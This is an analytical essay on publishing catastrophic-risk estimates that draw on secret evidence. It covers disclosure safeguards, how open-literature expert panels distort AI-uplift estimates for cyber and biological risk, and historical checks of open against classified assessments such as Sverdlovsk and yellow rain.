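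The compilation argument also has no obvious limit, because officials could apply it to almost any public archive. An organiser who faces it could ask for a test in which a small team uses the proposed public model, other open sources and a current AI system to try to recover the secret values. Someone with access to the real values would then score the guesses inside the secure facility. If the team succeeded, the organiser would know before release that the model was unsafe to publish, though a failed attempt wouldn't prove that it was safe.

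### Protections and their costs

Bands are the simplest protection, but like threshold results, they can hide a change. For example, a risk that doubles from 0.002 to 0.004 stays in the band from 0.001 to 0.01. Narrower bands would show the change but reveal more about p.

Delaying publication works best for secrets that become outdated. Once an agency has replaced a detection method, an old estimate of how often it failed is much less useful to an attacker. A physical difficulty in weapons development may last for decades, so a year's delay does little to protect information about it. Delay also makes a model less useful for decisions about AI, since a company may release a system and replace it before the estimate is published.

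A minimum panel size protects the experts. If two people publish their average, each can subtract their own estimate and find the other's. With six people, five would have to pool their answers to do this. But a change in membership can undo the protection. If six experts average 0.30, and the remaining five average 0.20 after one leaves, the person who left must have said

6 × 0.30 − 5 × 0.20 = 0.80

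assuming the others didn't change their minds. The organiser would have to replace several members at once or stop publishing averages. A larger panel also does nothing to hide a fact that all its members know. If 20 people have read that a certain defence fails 80 per cent of the time, their average will reveal it as clearly as one person's estimate would.

Withholding the structure stops readers from doing the division described at the start of this section, because they don't know which numbers to divide by. It also stops outsiders from noticing that the model omits a route to harm or a link between two nodes. The protection can end suddenly, because if someone leaks or guesses the structure, even years later, readers can work through every total the organiser has published.

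### Computing a total without seeing the inputs

Secure multiparty computation lets several people calculate a joint result without showing each other their numbers. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 20, 30 and 70 per cent. Each expert splits their number into three pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum |
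|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's estimate | 57 | −12 | −25 | 20 |
| B's estimate | −40 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| C's estimate | 15 | −8 | 63 | 70 |
| Total each person announces | 32 | 41 | 47 | 120 |

The announced totals add up to 120, so the average is 40 per cent, and nobody has seen anyone else's estimate. Real systems choose the pieces at random from a very large range, so a single piece reveals nothing.

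*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) proposed using the technique to measure risk to the whole financial system without exposing any firm's trade secrets. However, participants can still learn whatever the output lets them infer about each other's inputs, as *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) explains. Many versions also assume that everyone enters honest data. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which presents a simple method for very large groups, accounts for participants who collude to uncover someone's number but not for participants who lie about their own.

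MIT has tried a related approach with companies unwilling to disclose their losses from cyberattacks. Its platform, SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), performs calculations on encrypted data. Every participant must then use a private key to unlock the result, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*.

The first trial, in 2020, combined 50 security incidents from several large firms. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* gives the number of firms as seven, while a later paper by members of the team gives it as six. The trial identified three types of security failure that had each cost the group more than $1 million. One involved a defence that every firm said it had in place. No firm could have discovered that pattern from its own records. The trial also shows that competitors will contribute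 sensitive data if nobody else can read it.

Nobody could inspect the firms' data for mistakes. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* reports that one firm in the first trial formatted its data wrongly. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes a later trial with 25 US firms. The software checked each file before upload, but the researchers still couldn't clean the figures, which the firms had reported themselves.

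That trial also provides a real example of working backwards. Reynolds and colleagues published an average loss of $145,000 per incident and an expected loss of $9,280 per firm per year. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.064 incidents per firm per year. The data covered 25 firms for two and a half years, so the number of incidents was

0.064 × 25 × 2.5 = 4

The four incidents cost a total of $580,000. The paper suggests that the larger losses were around $450,000. Only one loss of that size fits into the total, so the other three would have averaged about $43,000. These figures don't identify any firm, but the firm that suffered the large loss could subtract it from the total and learn exactly what the other three incidents cost together.

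Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, confirmed that this is a general weakness. It used linear programming, a method for finding values that satisfy a set of constraints, to show that SCRAM's combined results can reveal sensitive information about individual participants. Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for small groups and proposed two others. One turns each number into yes-or-no questions and adds some random answers. The other groups similar values and publishes summaries of the groups. Larger samples also help, but few cleared panels could ever match the sample of 83 municipalities that Baral, Reynolds and colleagues used in *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*.

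For a catastrophic risk model, SCRAM's main limitation is that it hides who contributed what but reveals the result, which is often the part that must stay secret. Even if p were calculated under encryption, a classification reviewer would still have to decide whether to release it. The experts would also lose the chance to question an odd estimate, which is the purpose of the discussion round in an elicitation.

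The technique could be more useful between agencies. *Reduce to the Max* also describes a way to multiply private numbers, so two agencies could in principle combine their secret nodes without showing them to each other. They would need permission to run the software. The product would also be wrong if a hidden fact affected both nodes, and encryption can't correct for a link that neither agency knows about.

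### Tiered disclosure

Tiered disclosure gives audiences different amounts of detail, according to their clearance or legal mandate. The workshop participants supported sharing the general findings of risk models widely, while restricting detailed scenarios, parameter values or parts of a model's structure to trusted technical bodies. Some wanted to share different threat models with different audiences. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiers over publishing everything or nothing, but they say the design of such a system needs further research. They also report a suggestion to protect people who disclose a risk in good faith from legal liability, since a developer or agency might otherwise not disclose it until it had a fix.

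Participants suggested that a model's structure may often be more useful to share than its parameter values, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. This fits the bottleneck problem fairly well, because a reader looking at a diagram of three consecutive steps would need the parameter values to tell which step is hardest.

Some model structures can reveal sensitive information even without probabilities. If five routes to a harm all pass through one node, anyone can see the bottleneck. A diagram might also include a route that most attackers would never have considered. The participants seem to have allowed for this, since they included structural components among the details that modellers might hold back. An organiser can merge several sensitive steps into one broadly named node, but outsiders then can't test how much an AI system helps with each step.

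The tiers also have to be safe when combined. Suppose the public receives the structure and the values of 0.05 and 0.2, while an AI company receives the exact total of 0.002 so that it can check whether it has crossed a risk limit. The company can then calculate that p is 0.2, so the organiser has in effect given it access to the secret node. Two audiences that receive different threat models could likewise compare them. One office therefore needs to record every release to every tier and check each new release against all the others.

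## How a panel of open-literature experts distorts an estimate

An organiser can avoid clearances, secure rooms and classification reviews by recruiting only open-literature experts, whose knowledge comes from published and other unrestricted sources. Their estimates are much easier to publish and criticise. But the panel may misjudge a node for reasons none of its members can see, which can make an attack look either easier or harder than it is.

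### Hidden obstacles and hidden shortcuts

Published accounts of a difficult technical task tend to explain how it works in principle. People who have attempted it in a secret programme may know that a step which looks routine on paper usually fails. Experts who don't know this will overestimate an attacker's chance of success. Secret programmes can also find easier methods, and an intelligence agency may know that a group already has outside help. Experts who don't know about such advantages will underestimate the chance of success.

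Both errors can occur in one model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open panel gives attackers a 0.4 chance of acquiring a capability and then a 0.1 chance of escaping detection, for a total of 0.04. A hidden obstacle cuts the true chance of acquiring the capability to 0.1, while a hidden weakness in the defences raises the chance of escaping detection to 0.3. The true total is 0.03, so the panel's estimate is a third too high. If the obstacle cut the chance of acquiring the capability only to 0.2, the true total would be 0.06, and the panel's estimate would be a third too low.

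The direction of the total error therefore depends on which hidden fact has the larger effect, and the panel doesn't know that either fact exists. Even if the errors nearly cancel, the panel gives bad advice. In the example with a true total of 0.03, the panel would conclude that detection is the attackers' main difficulty, when acquiring the capability is harder.

Estimates of uplift can also be too high or too low. Suppose the panel thinks an AI system raises the chance of acquiring the capability from 0.4 to 0.6. If an obstacle the panel does not know about cuts both figures to a quarter, the true change is from 0.1 to 0.15. The relative increase is still 50 per cent, but the absolute gain is 0.05 instead of 0.2. If the AI system gets attackers past the obstacle, their chance rises sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6, and the panel has underestimated the uplift.

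Experts can make some allowance for what they don't know. Suppose an expert would answer 0.4 if there were no hidden obstacle and 0.1 if there were one, and thinks the two cases equally likely. The expert could then answer 0.25, the average. That answer will be wrong whether or not the obstacle exists, but over many nodes such errors should roughly cancel. An organiser could prompt this adjustment by asking each expert how likely it is that someone with secret evidence would halve or double the expert's estimate. It is hard to find a basis for answering that question. Secrets that later became public provide some evidence of how often outsiders missed something important, though only for the cases that governments chose to release.

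### Cases that never become public

Open-literature experts also learn from past attacks, but the public record of those attacks is not a representative sample. If 20 out of 100 attempts at some task succeed, the true success rate is 20%, but the rate these experts see depends on which attempts become public.

| | All attempts | Public record if successes are conspicuous | Public record if successes stay hidden |
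|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Failures | 80 | 4 | 40 |
| Apparent success rate | 20% | 71% | 5% |

Successful extortion by hackers is fairly conspicuous. But a successful covert weapons programme may stay hidden, while a failed plot can end in a public trial. An expert who has read every published case could therefore give far too high an estimate for one node of the risk model and far too low an estimate for another.

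*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in cybersecurity. Attackers publish very little, and mostly about successful attacks. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can only report attacks they have noticed. Figures for how often a particular kind of attacker succeeds at a particular step are rare, and sources differ widely on the same statistic.

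Public cases can also exaggerate attackers' persistence. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the share of would-be attackers who would keep working on a biological weapon for a year. Case studies of terrorists and criminals suggested between 5 and 45 per cent. Biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters surveyed on the question put it at about 5 per cent, and Righetti settled on 8 per cent. The case studies probably overstate the share, because someone who gives up after a few weeks rarely leaves a public record. Most of the available data also come from shootings and bombings, since there have been few biological plots.

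A few famous cases can also dominate a panel's thinking. Ten experts may believe they are each drawing on a whole career's knowledge when most of them are remembering the same three attacks.

### Cleared members who abstain or hint

Some members of an open panel may have clearances but be unable to use their classified knowledge there. Suppose two of ten members have seen evidence that a probability is 0.1, while the other eight put it at 0.5. If all ten gave their real opinion, the average would be 0.42. If the two abstain, it is 0.5. The median is 0.5 in both cases, so an organiser who reports medians would see no difference. The greater loss is in the discussion, where the two might have persuaded the others if they had been free to share their evidence.

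These abstentions tend to fall on the nodes where the members know the most. Averaging the remaining answers assumes the missing ones would have been similar, which is least likely to be true at those nodes.

A vague hint can be worse than silence. If a former official says a step is "less simple than it looks", the other panelists don't know whether to cut their estimates by a tenth or by nine-tenths, and the official may only be repeating something from a public journal. The panel can prevent both such hints and refusals that give information away by agreeing beforehand which nodes all cleared members will skip.

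### Why more experts of the same kind barely help

Experts who have read the same literature share some of their errors. Adding more of them to the panel averages out only the errors they don't share.

Suppose each expert's error has variance s², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. To find the variance of the average of n experts, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², and divide by n²:

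[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] ÷ n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the term (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but the variance never falls below s²r. With s = 1 and r = 0.6, the standard error is √0.64, or 0.80, for ten experts and √0.604, or 0.78, for a hundred.

Now add to the original ten a single expert who is just as error-prone as each of them, but whose errors are independent of theirs. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, which gives the newcomer 39 per cent of the weight and the ten together 61 per cent. The variance of the combined estimate is

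1 ÷ (1/0.64 + 1/1) = 0.39

and the standard error is 0.62. To give these numbers a concrete meaning, measure errors in powers of ten, so that s = 1 means an expert is typically wrong by a factor of ten.

| Panel | Standard error | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 open-literature experts | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| 100 open-literature experts | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| 10, plus one independent expert with equal weight | 0.73 | 5.4 |
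| 10, plus one independent expert with the best weight | 0.62 | 4.2 |

Adding one independent expert to a panel of ten who rely on the open literature improves the estimate more than adding 90 more experts like them, even if the organiser gives all eleven the same weight. But equal weighting loses more than half of the benefit the independent expert could bring.

The calculation assumes that the experts' errors average out to zero, that they are all equally error-prone, and that the organiser knows the correlation. Nobody can measure that correlation for a node whose true value is unknown, so the organiser has to guess the weights.

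The assumption of independence matters most. If the newcomer's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of each original member, the best possible standard error is 0.73. If the correlation is 0.6, it is 0.80, and the newcomer is no more useful than an eleventh open-literature expert. A cleared expert probably studied the same textbooks and reads the same journals as the other members, and may know no more than they do about AI. Secret evidence can also be wrong, but it doesn't have to be very good to help. An independent newcomer whose errors are twice as large as the others' would still reduce the standard error to 0.74, which is lower than any number of open-literature experts could achieve in this example.

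Shared errors are hard to notice because they don't make experts disagree. With r = 0.6, the ten experts' answers would typically have a standard deviation of only 0.63. An organiser who treated the answers as independent would divide this by √10 and report a standard error of 0.20, when the true figure is 0.80. With a hundred experts, the reported figure would fall to 0.06, but the true one would hardly change.

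A panel's accuracy can depend heavily on a single fact. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of five AI-simulated experts predict how well an AI agent would score on a cybersecurity benchmark, given other agents' scores. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the predictions correlated negatively with the true scores on two of the three benchmarks (−0.22 and −0.40). Describing the benchmark barely helped. When the panels had both the description and the agents' names, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92. All five members lacked the same information, so adding a sixth who also lacked it would presumably not have helped.

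### The cyber panels

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (cited in other papers as Barrett et al.) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts with an established record or experience of similar studies, and nine agreed to take part. These experts gave estimates for only one model, in which a criminal group of about ten people uses ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Simulated experts, all based on the same AI model, estimated AI's effects in the other eight.

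An earlier pilot by some of the same researchers had similar trouble with recruitment. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited 20 experts from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and government. Eleven accepted, but only seven answered every question. The baseline was a 25 per cent chance that a criminal group could develop and deploy malware without AI. The experts raised this to 30 to 35 per cent with the AI models of the time, and to 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks in the study. They disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded answers from two who had misunderstood the question.

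In both studies, most invitees did not complete the work. If people with sensitive jobs are more likely to decline, the panel will know less about secret operations than the invitation list suggests. The pilot paid $200 to those "who could accept compensation", so its organizers evidently expected that some could not, as is often true of government employees.

The ransomware study acknowledges that much of the data it would ideally have used is not public, and suggests that later work could use a "more privileged dataset", such as a collection of incidents from Google's threat intelligence staff and the security company Mandiant. Such records may be commercially sensitive without being classified, so a modeller could improve on the open literature here without recruiting anyone with a clearance.

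Murray and colleagues didn't consider their estimates too hazardous to publish. The study includes a full example of a model without AI, and they argue that publishing detailed numbers lets other experts find exactly where they disagree. In the models for seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 had already increased expected losses. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

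For espionage by a leading state, where public evidence is much thinner than for ransomware, the study oddly found that the best AI systems appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers, and they also gave narrower ranges than the model without AI, which lowered the average further. The AI model simulating them was trained largely on public text, which contains little about how the most capable states operate. The researchers attribute the result partly to how the simulated experts handled uncertainty, so it isn't clear how much missing knowledge contributed.

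For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The close agreement on probabilities is reassuring about the reasoning behind them, but both groups rely heavily on the same public sources and could easily have missed the same non-public fact.

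Panels can also disagree for reasons other than missing knowledge. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the human study with their own AI panels, the AI and human answers to one question differed systematically. They traced the gap to ambiguous wording, and a clearer version of the question produced consistent estimates. An organiser should rule out such causes before concluding that two panels differ because of secret knowledge.

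The models also have two omissions, both known to the researchers, that bias the estimate in opposite directions. They leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI, which makes the risk look too high, and entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack, which makes it look too low. Neither omission involves secret information, but nobody can say which is larger.

### The biological panels

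*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to the institute's summary, 78 per cent of the experts had a doctorate, and 59 per cent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They included academics from leading laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. The list doesn't include intelligence agencies or weapons laboratories, though some of the experts may have worked in one.

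The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The figure rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a demanding laboratory task. With stronger safeguards on AI models and mandatory checks by certain suppliers, it fell back to 0.4 per cent.

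Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and a partner organisation then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched them by April 2025. This error had nothing to do with government secrets, and a weapons scientist with a Top Secret clearance might well have made it too. But the participants had estimated the risk *given* the capability, so their answer was still usable despite the mistaken date. A reader could replace 0.3 per cent with a figure closer to 1.5 per cent as soon as the test result came out.

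A later survey found an error in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a randomised trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks. Some beginners had only the internet, and others also had mid-2025 AI models.

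| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 predictions | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial found no significant benefit from AI, and the median prediction was too high in every group. The virologists did worst, but there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups may be due to chance. Perhaps people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. If so, cleared weapons scientists could make the same mistake, and their errors would be less independent of the virologists' errors than their access to secrets suggests.

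Similar groups of experts underestimated AI's progress on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. The first mistake lowers a risk estimate and the second raises it. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The trial can't show how much newer models would help, and the participants expected AI to become more helpful.

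Righetti's report for GovAI, a research organisation, covers a narrower danger: a deliberate epidemic, started by one to five people, that kills more than 10,000. Righetti multiplies estimates such as the number of capable people, the share who would attempt an attack and the share who would succeed. In the main scenario, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete a difficult laboratory task, and also helps attackers plan. The estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent range for the chance without AI spans a factor of 70, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent.

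Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the chance rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The reviewers could see Righetti's numbers, which may have drawn their answers closer to his. Righetti also co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's study and used its survey as evidence, so the two biological studies are not independent.

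Righetti is unusually specific about where secret evidence could matter. The report gives a low rating to the available evidence on what share of capable people would try to cause an epidemic, and notes that national security organisations may have private data. If an agency knew that such intentions were three times as common as Righetti assumed, the 1.0 per cent chance would rise to about 3 per cent; if a third as common, it would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Such agencies may know just as much about how often the authorities stop a plot, another input to the model.

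The report is public, and readers can enter their own assumptions in an online version of the model, so someone with access to secret data could run it privately with better numbers. Righetti also proposes that judges chosen by the US national security community should decide whether an AI system has crossed two of the report's three danger thresholds. That would bring some restricted knowledge into the assessment without asking the judges to publish their reasons.

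### Tests without classified data

AI developers face the same limitation when they test their own models. In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that its lack of classified data limited its assessment of nuclear risks. A modeller can't tell from this warning whether to raise or lower the company's estimate. The testers might have failed to recognise a dangerous answer, or they might have judged a plausible answer dangerous when a weapons designer would have known it was wrong.

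Some organisations leave out classified information by choice. RAND (2024) studied whether AI chatbots could help people plan biological attacks. The study used no classified information and did not require its researchers to have security clearances. RAND explained this choice because others had argued that cleared researchers should take part in such tests. It also withheld details that could help an attacker.

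### The Lugar survey

Most forecasts about catastrophic attacks are too recent to check. One exception is a 2004–2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, a leading advocate of controls on weapons of mass destruction. Booker, Baxter and Scouras reviewed it for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). Lugar and his staff identified 132 experts they knew, and 85 took part, some after a personal call from the senator.

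| Forecast | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in an attack, within 10 years | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack, within 10 years | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack, within 10 years | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological attack on a major part of a city, within 5 years | 25% | 27.1% |
| New nuclear-armed countries, within 10 years | 4 | 4 |
| New nuclear-armed countries, within 20 years | 6 | 7.5 |

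None of the attacks had happened by the time Booker and colleagues wrote. That is weaker evidence against the experts than it may seem. If the average forecasts were correct and the four risks were independent, the chance of no attack in the stated periods would be

0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.729 = 0.24

A forecaster who had given each attack a 2 per cent chance would have put the probability of this outcome at 0.92. The result therefore favours the more optimistic forecaster by a little less than four to one, which would not persuade anyone who already had strong reason to expect attacks.

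The forecasts of new nuclear-armed countries did much worse. Only North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, could count towards the total by 2025. If countries acquired weapons independently at an average of 7.5 every 20 years, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 0.5 per cent. One country's weapon may prompt its neighbours to build their own, so a total that low is more likely than 0.5 per cent. Even so, the experts clearly expected far more proliferation than occurred.

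The reason is unclear. The experts may not have known how hard it is for a country to build a weapon in secret, or how much governments were doing to prevent it. Lugar also wanted to draw attention to the danger, and he may have known more people who shared his concern than people who did not. The survey also does not isolate the views of open-literature experts, because its report describes the respondents only as experts in non-proliferation and national security, and a senator's contacts in that field probably included many people with clearances.

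Some problems with the survey were visible without any secret knowledge. The median estimate for the chance of a chemical attack was 15 per cent over both five years and ten. If the annual risk stayed the same, a 15 per cent chance over five years would become 28 per cent over ten. The questions referred to "major" attacks with "numerous fatalities" without giving a number, so two experts could disagree about whether an attack qualified. Booker and colleagues also found unusually many answers between 50 and 59 per cent, and people often say 50 per cent when they have no idea.

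Lugar warned readers that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues examined nearly two decades of documents that cited it and found that most took the results at face value despite the warning. An organiser who publishes an open panel's estimate with a note about missing classified evidence should expect many readers to repeat the number without the note.

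## Cases in which open and secret assessments could later be checked

Most estimates about secret weapons programmes never get checked, because the programmes stay secret. Occasionally a government collapses, a scientist defects or an army invades, and historians can compare what outside experts believed with what cleared analysts believed. They have been able to do this, at least in part, for three Cold War disputes and for the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons. In a fifth case, a US laboratory in the 1960s tested how far people could get without secret information.

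### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent outside scientists found this believable. The best known was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons. In 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about the disease, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes several facts that supported the Soviet explanation. Vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones, and an American professor living in the city that April had noticed nothing unusual.

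US intelligence came to suspect an accident at a military laboratory. In October 1979 the CIA had little more than emigrants' rumours, which it considered insufficient. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring, and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. By March 1980, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, an interagency committee had concluded that an accident at the compound caused the outbreak. The committee also saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved weapons stocks, but thought there was too little evidence of current production.

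In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President Bush that the American account was correct. Meselson led a team to the city that June and returned in August 1993. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) used interviews and wind records to place nearly all the victims in a narrow zone downwind of the compound.

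The intelligence analysts were right about the cause but probably wrong that some victims fell ill later from eating contaminated meat. This was how they explained why deaths had continued for nearly two months. Meselson had objected that he saw no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease. Studies from the 1950s, which researchers rediscovered after the Cold War, showed that people can fall ill weeks after inhaling spores, so inhalation alone could explain the late deaths.

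The two sides never agreed on how much had escaped. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, an amount that could have come from defensive research, which the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons allows. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had estimated up to 10 kilograms, at least 10,000 times as much. Former members of the Soviet programme later described the compound as a production site. Their accounts make defensive research an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how much escaped.

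Sverdlovsk isn't a simple case of secret evidence proving better than open evidence. The CIA had asked Meselson to review its reports, and he doubted them partly because most came second-hand from Soviet doctors. In the 1980s, neither he nor the CIA had the autopsy slides that later helped change his mind, which were in Soviet hands. Wampler and Blanton also report the view that scientists and intelligence analysts were applying different standards of proof. A risk modeller could have used a probability estimate from either side without waiting for proof.

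The outbreak is evidence about one node in the model, whether a state has a covert weapons programme. If every later step requires such a programme, someone who accepts a false innocent explanation for the outbreak and halves that node's probability also halves the estimate of total risk.

### Yellow rain

From the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos and resistance fighters from Cambodia reported that aircraft had sprayed them with poison, most often a yellow liquid that fell like rain. Meselson and other academic scientists came to believe that the yellow spots the refugees handed in were wild honeybee droppings, and *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) sets out the evidence. The spots consisted mainly of pollen, and a specialist who examined some of them found that no two contained the same mixture, even on the same leaf. In March 1984, Meselson and two bee experts watched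 bees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of similar spots over an acre or more within minutes. Chinese scientists had described such a shower in 1977, after villagers mistook it for poison from aircraft.

In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies with weapons made from fungal toxins. The CIA's *Use of Toxins and Other Lethal Chemicals in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (1982) called this the hypothesis that best fitted all the evidence. The agency's analysts had refugees' testimony, laboratory results, defectors' accounts and intelligence on military operations. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) recounts that officials also said they had "compelling" secret evidence but refused to release it.

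Other laboratories could not reproduce the results on which the government relied.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Samples with toxins |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota, under contract | About 80 blood and urine samples | Nearly 40% |
| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental samples | None |
| UK Ministry of Defence, Porton Down | About 50 environmental, 20 biomedical | None |
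| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 | None |

The Minnesota laboratory had previously worked with much larger amounts of the same toxins, so contamination may have caused false positives. The Army and British laboratories found no toxins, even in a sample for which Minnesota had reported its highest level. Officials replied that the toxins had decayed in the meantime. Tucker cites a Navy experiment in which toxins disappeared from leaves in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson, however, know of no evidence that the toxins would decay under the conditions in which the two laboratories kept their samples.

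The interviews were also weak. An Army team in 1979 interviewed only refugees who claimed to have seen or suffered an attack, and its questionnaire assumed that one had happened. From 1983 to 1986, a joint team from the State and Defense departments re-interviewed some of the witnesses and compared their accounts with those of their neighbours. One man who had described seeing six deaths "with his own eyes" later said that others had told him about them. In November 1985 the team reported that information on attacks against the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government never publicised this finding, and the critics learned of it from declassified telegrams.

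Some of the best evidence against the official claim was therefore secret too. Haig's 1982 report to Congress relied on a Lao pilot who thought he had fired poison rockets. A classified telegram sent more than a year earlier had reported that a US Air Force pilot questioned the man and found this very unlikely. A retired CIA officer later wrote that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers debriefed during a two-year tour knew anything about such weapons, and that the agency's analysts disliked this answer. Outsiders could have used these reports to challenge the claim, but they couldn't see them.

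Some researchers still defend part of the government's case. Katz and Singer reanalysed 8,529 declassified pages in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007). They sorted the evidence into 12 blocks, then ranked each by its reliability and by how well it supported competing explanations. They concluded that the evidence strongly but not definitively supported the claim that chemical or biological weapons were used. Between 1979 and 1982, refugees' reports matched other intelligence more than 60 per cent of the time. However, Katz and Singer acknowledge that a researcher's bias can greatly affect the rankings. They had tested the method on cases with known answers, including Sverdlovsk, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law and Order*, but success on those is weak evidence that it works on a case that is still open.

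The two sides describe the blood and urine tests differently. Katz and Singer count 26 positive results among 146 alleged victims and none among the controls, the people tested for comparison. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report by military medical intelligence that lists 24 positives among 146 controls. The matching totals of 146 may be a coincidence, or someone may have mislabelled a group. If so many controls did test positive, the tests can't show that anyone was attacked.

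The bee explanation for the yellow spots is very well supported, and Haig's specific charge now looks wrong. It is much harder to prove that nobody used any chemical weapon in the region for a decade. The US government was still repeating its accusation in 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987, *Yellow Rain*) and had not withdrawn it when Tucker wrote in 2001. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the debate has never been settled to everyone's satisfaction. The poet Mai Der Vang, a daughter of Hmong refugees, spent months reading the declassified files before writing about them. She objects to how others dismissed the Hmong testimony.

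In a risk model, the mistake would affect the historical attack rate. Tucker gives totals of 384 reported attacks in Laos and Cambodia from 1975 through 1981, with at least 7,481 deaths. A modeller who took these reports at face value would enter a baseline of nearly 60 attacks a year, with about 20 deaths in each, when the correct number of attacks may be zero.

### The scale of the Soviet programme

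The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty, and outside scientists had little independent evidence that it was violating the treaty on a large scale. Some thought that even if there had been an accidental release at Sverdlovsk, it might have come from permitted research. The yellow rain affair probably also made Meselson more sceptical of accusations from the same intelligence agencies.

An invented example shows how distrust of an agency can weaken its accusations. Suppose an outsider sees a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a state has a hidden programme, and an agency then accuses the state of having one. If the outsider believes that the agency accuses 90 per cent of guilty states and 10 per cent of innocent ones, the accusation multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 4, or a 69 per cent chance. If the outsider believes that it accuses 90 per cent of guilty states but 45 per cent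 of innocent ones, the accusation only doubles the odds, to 2 to 4, or a 33 per cent chance.

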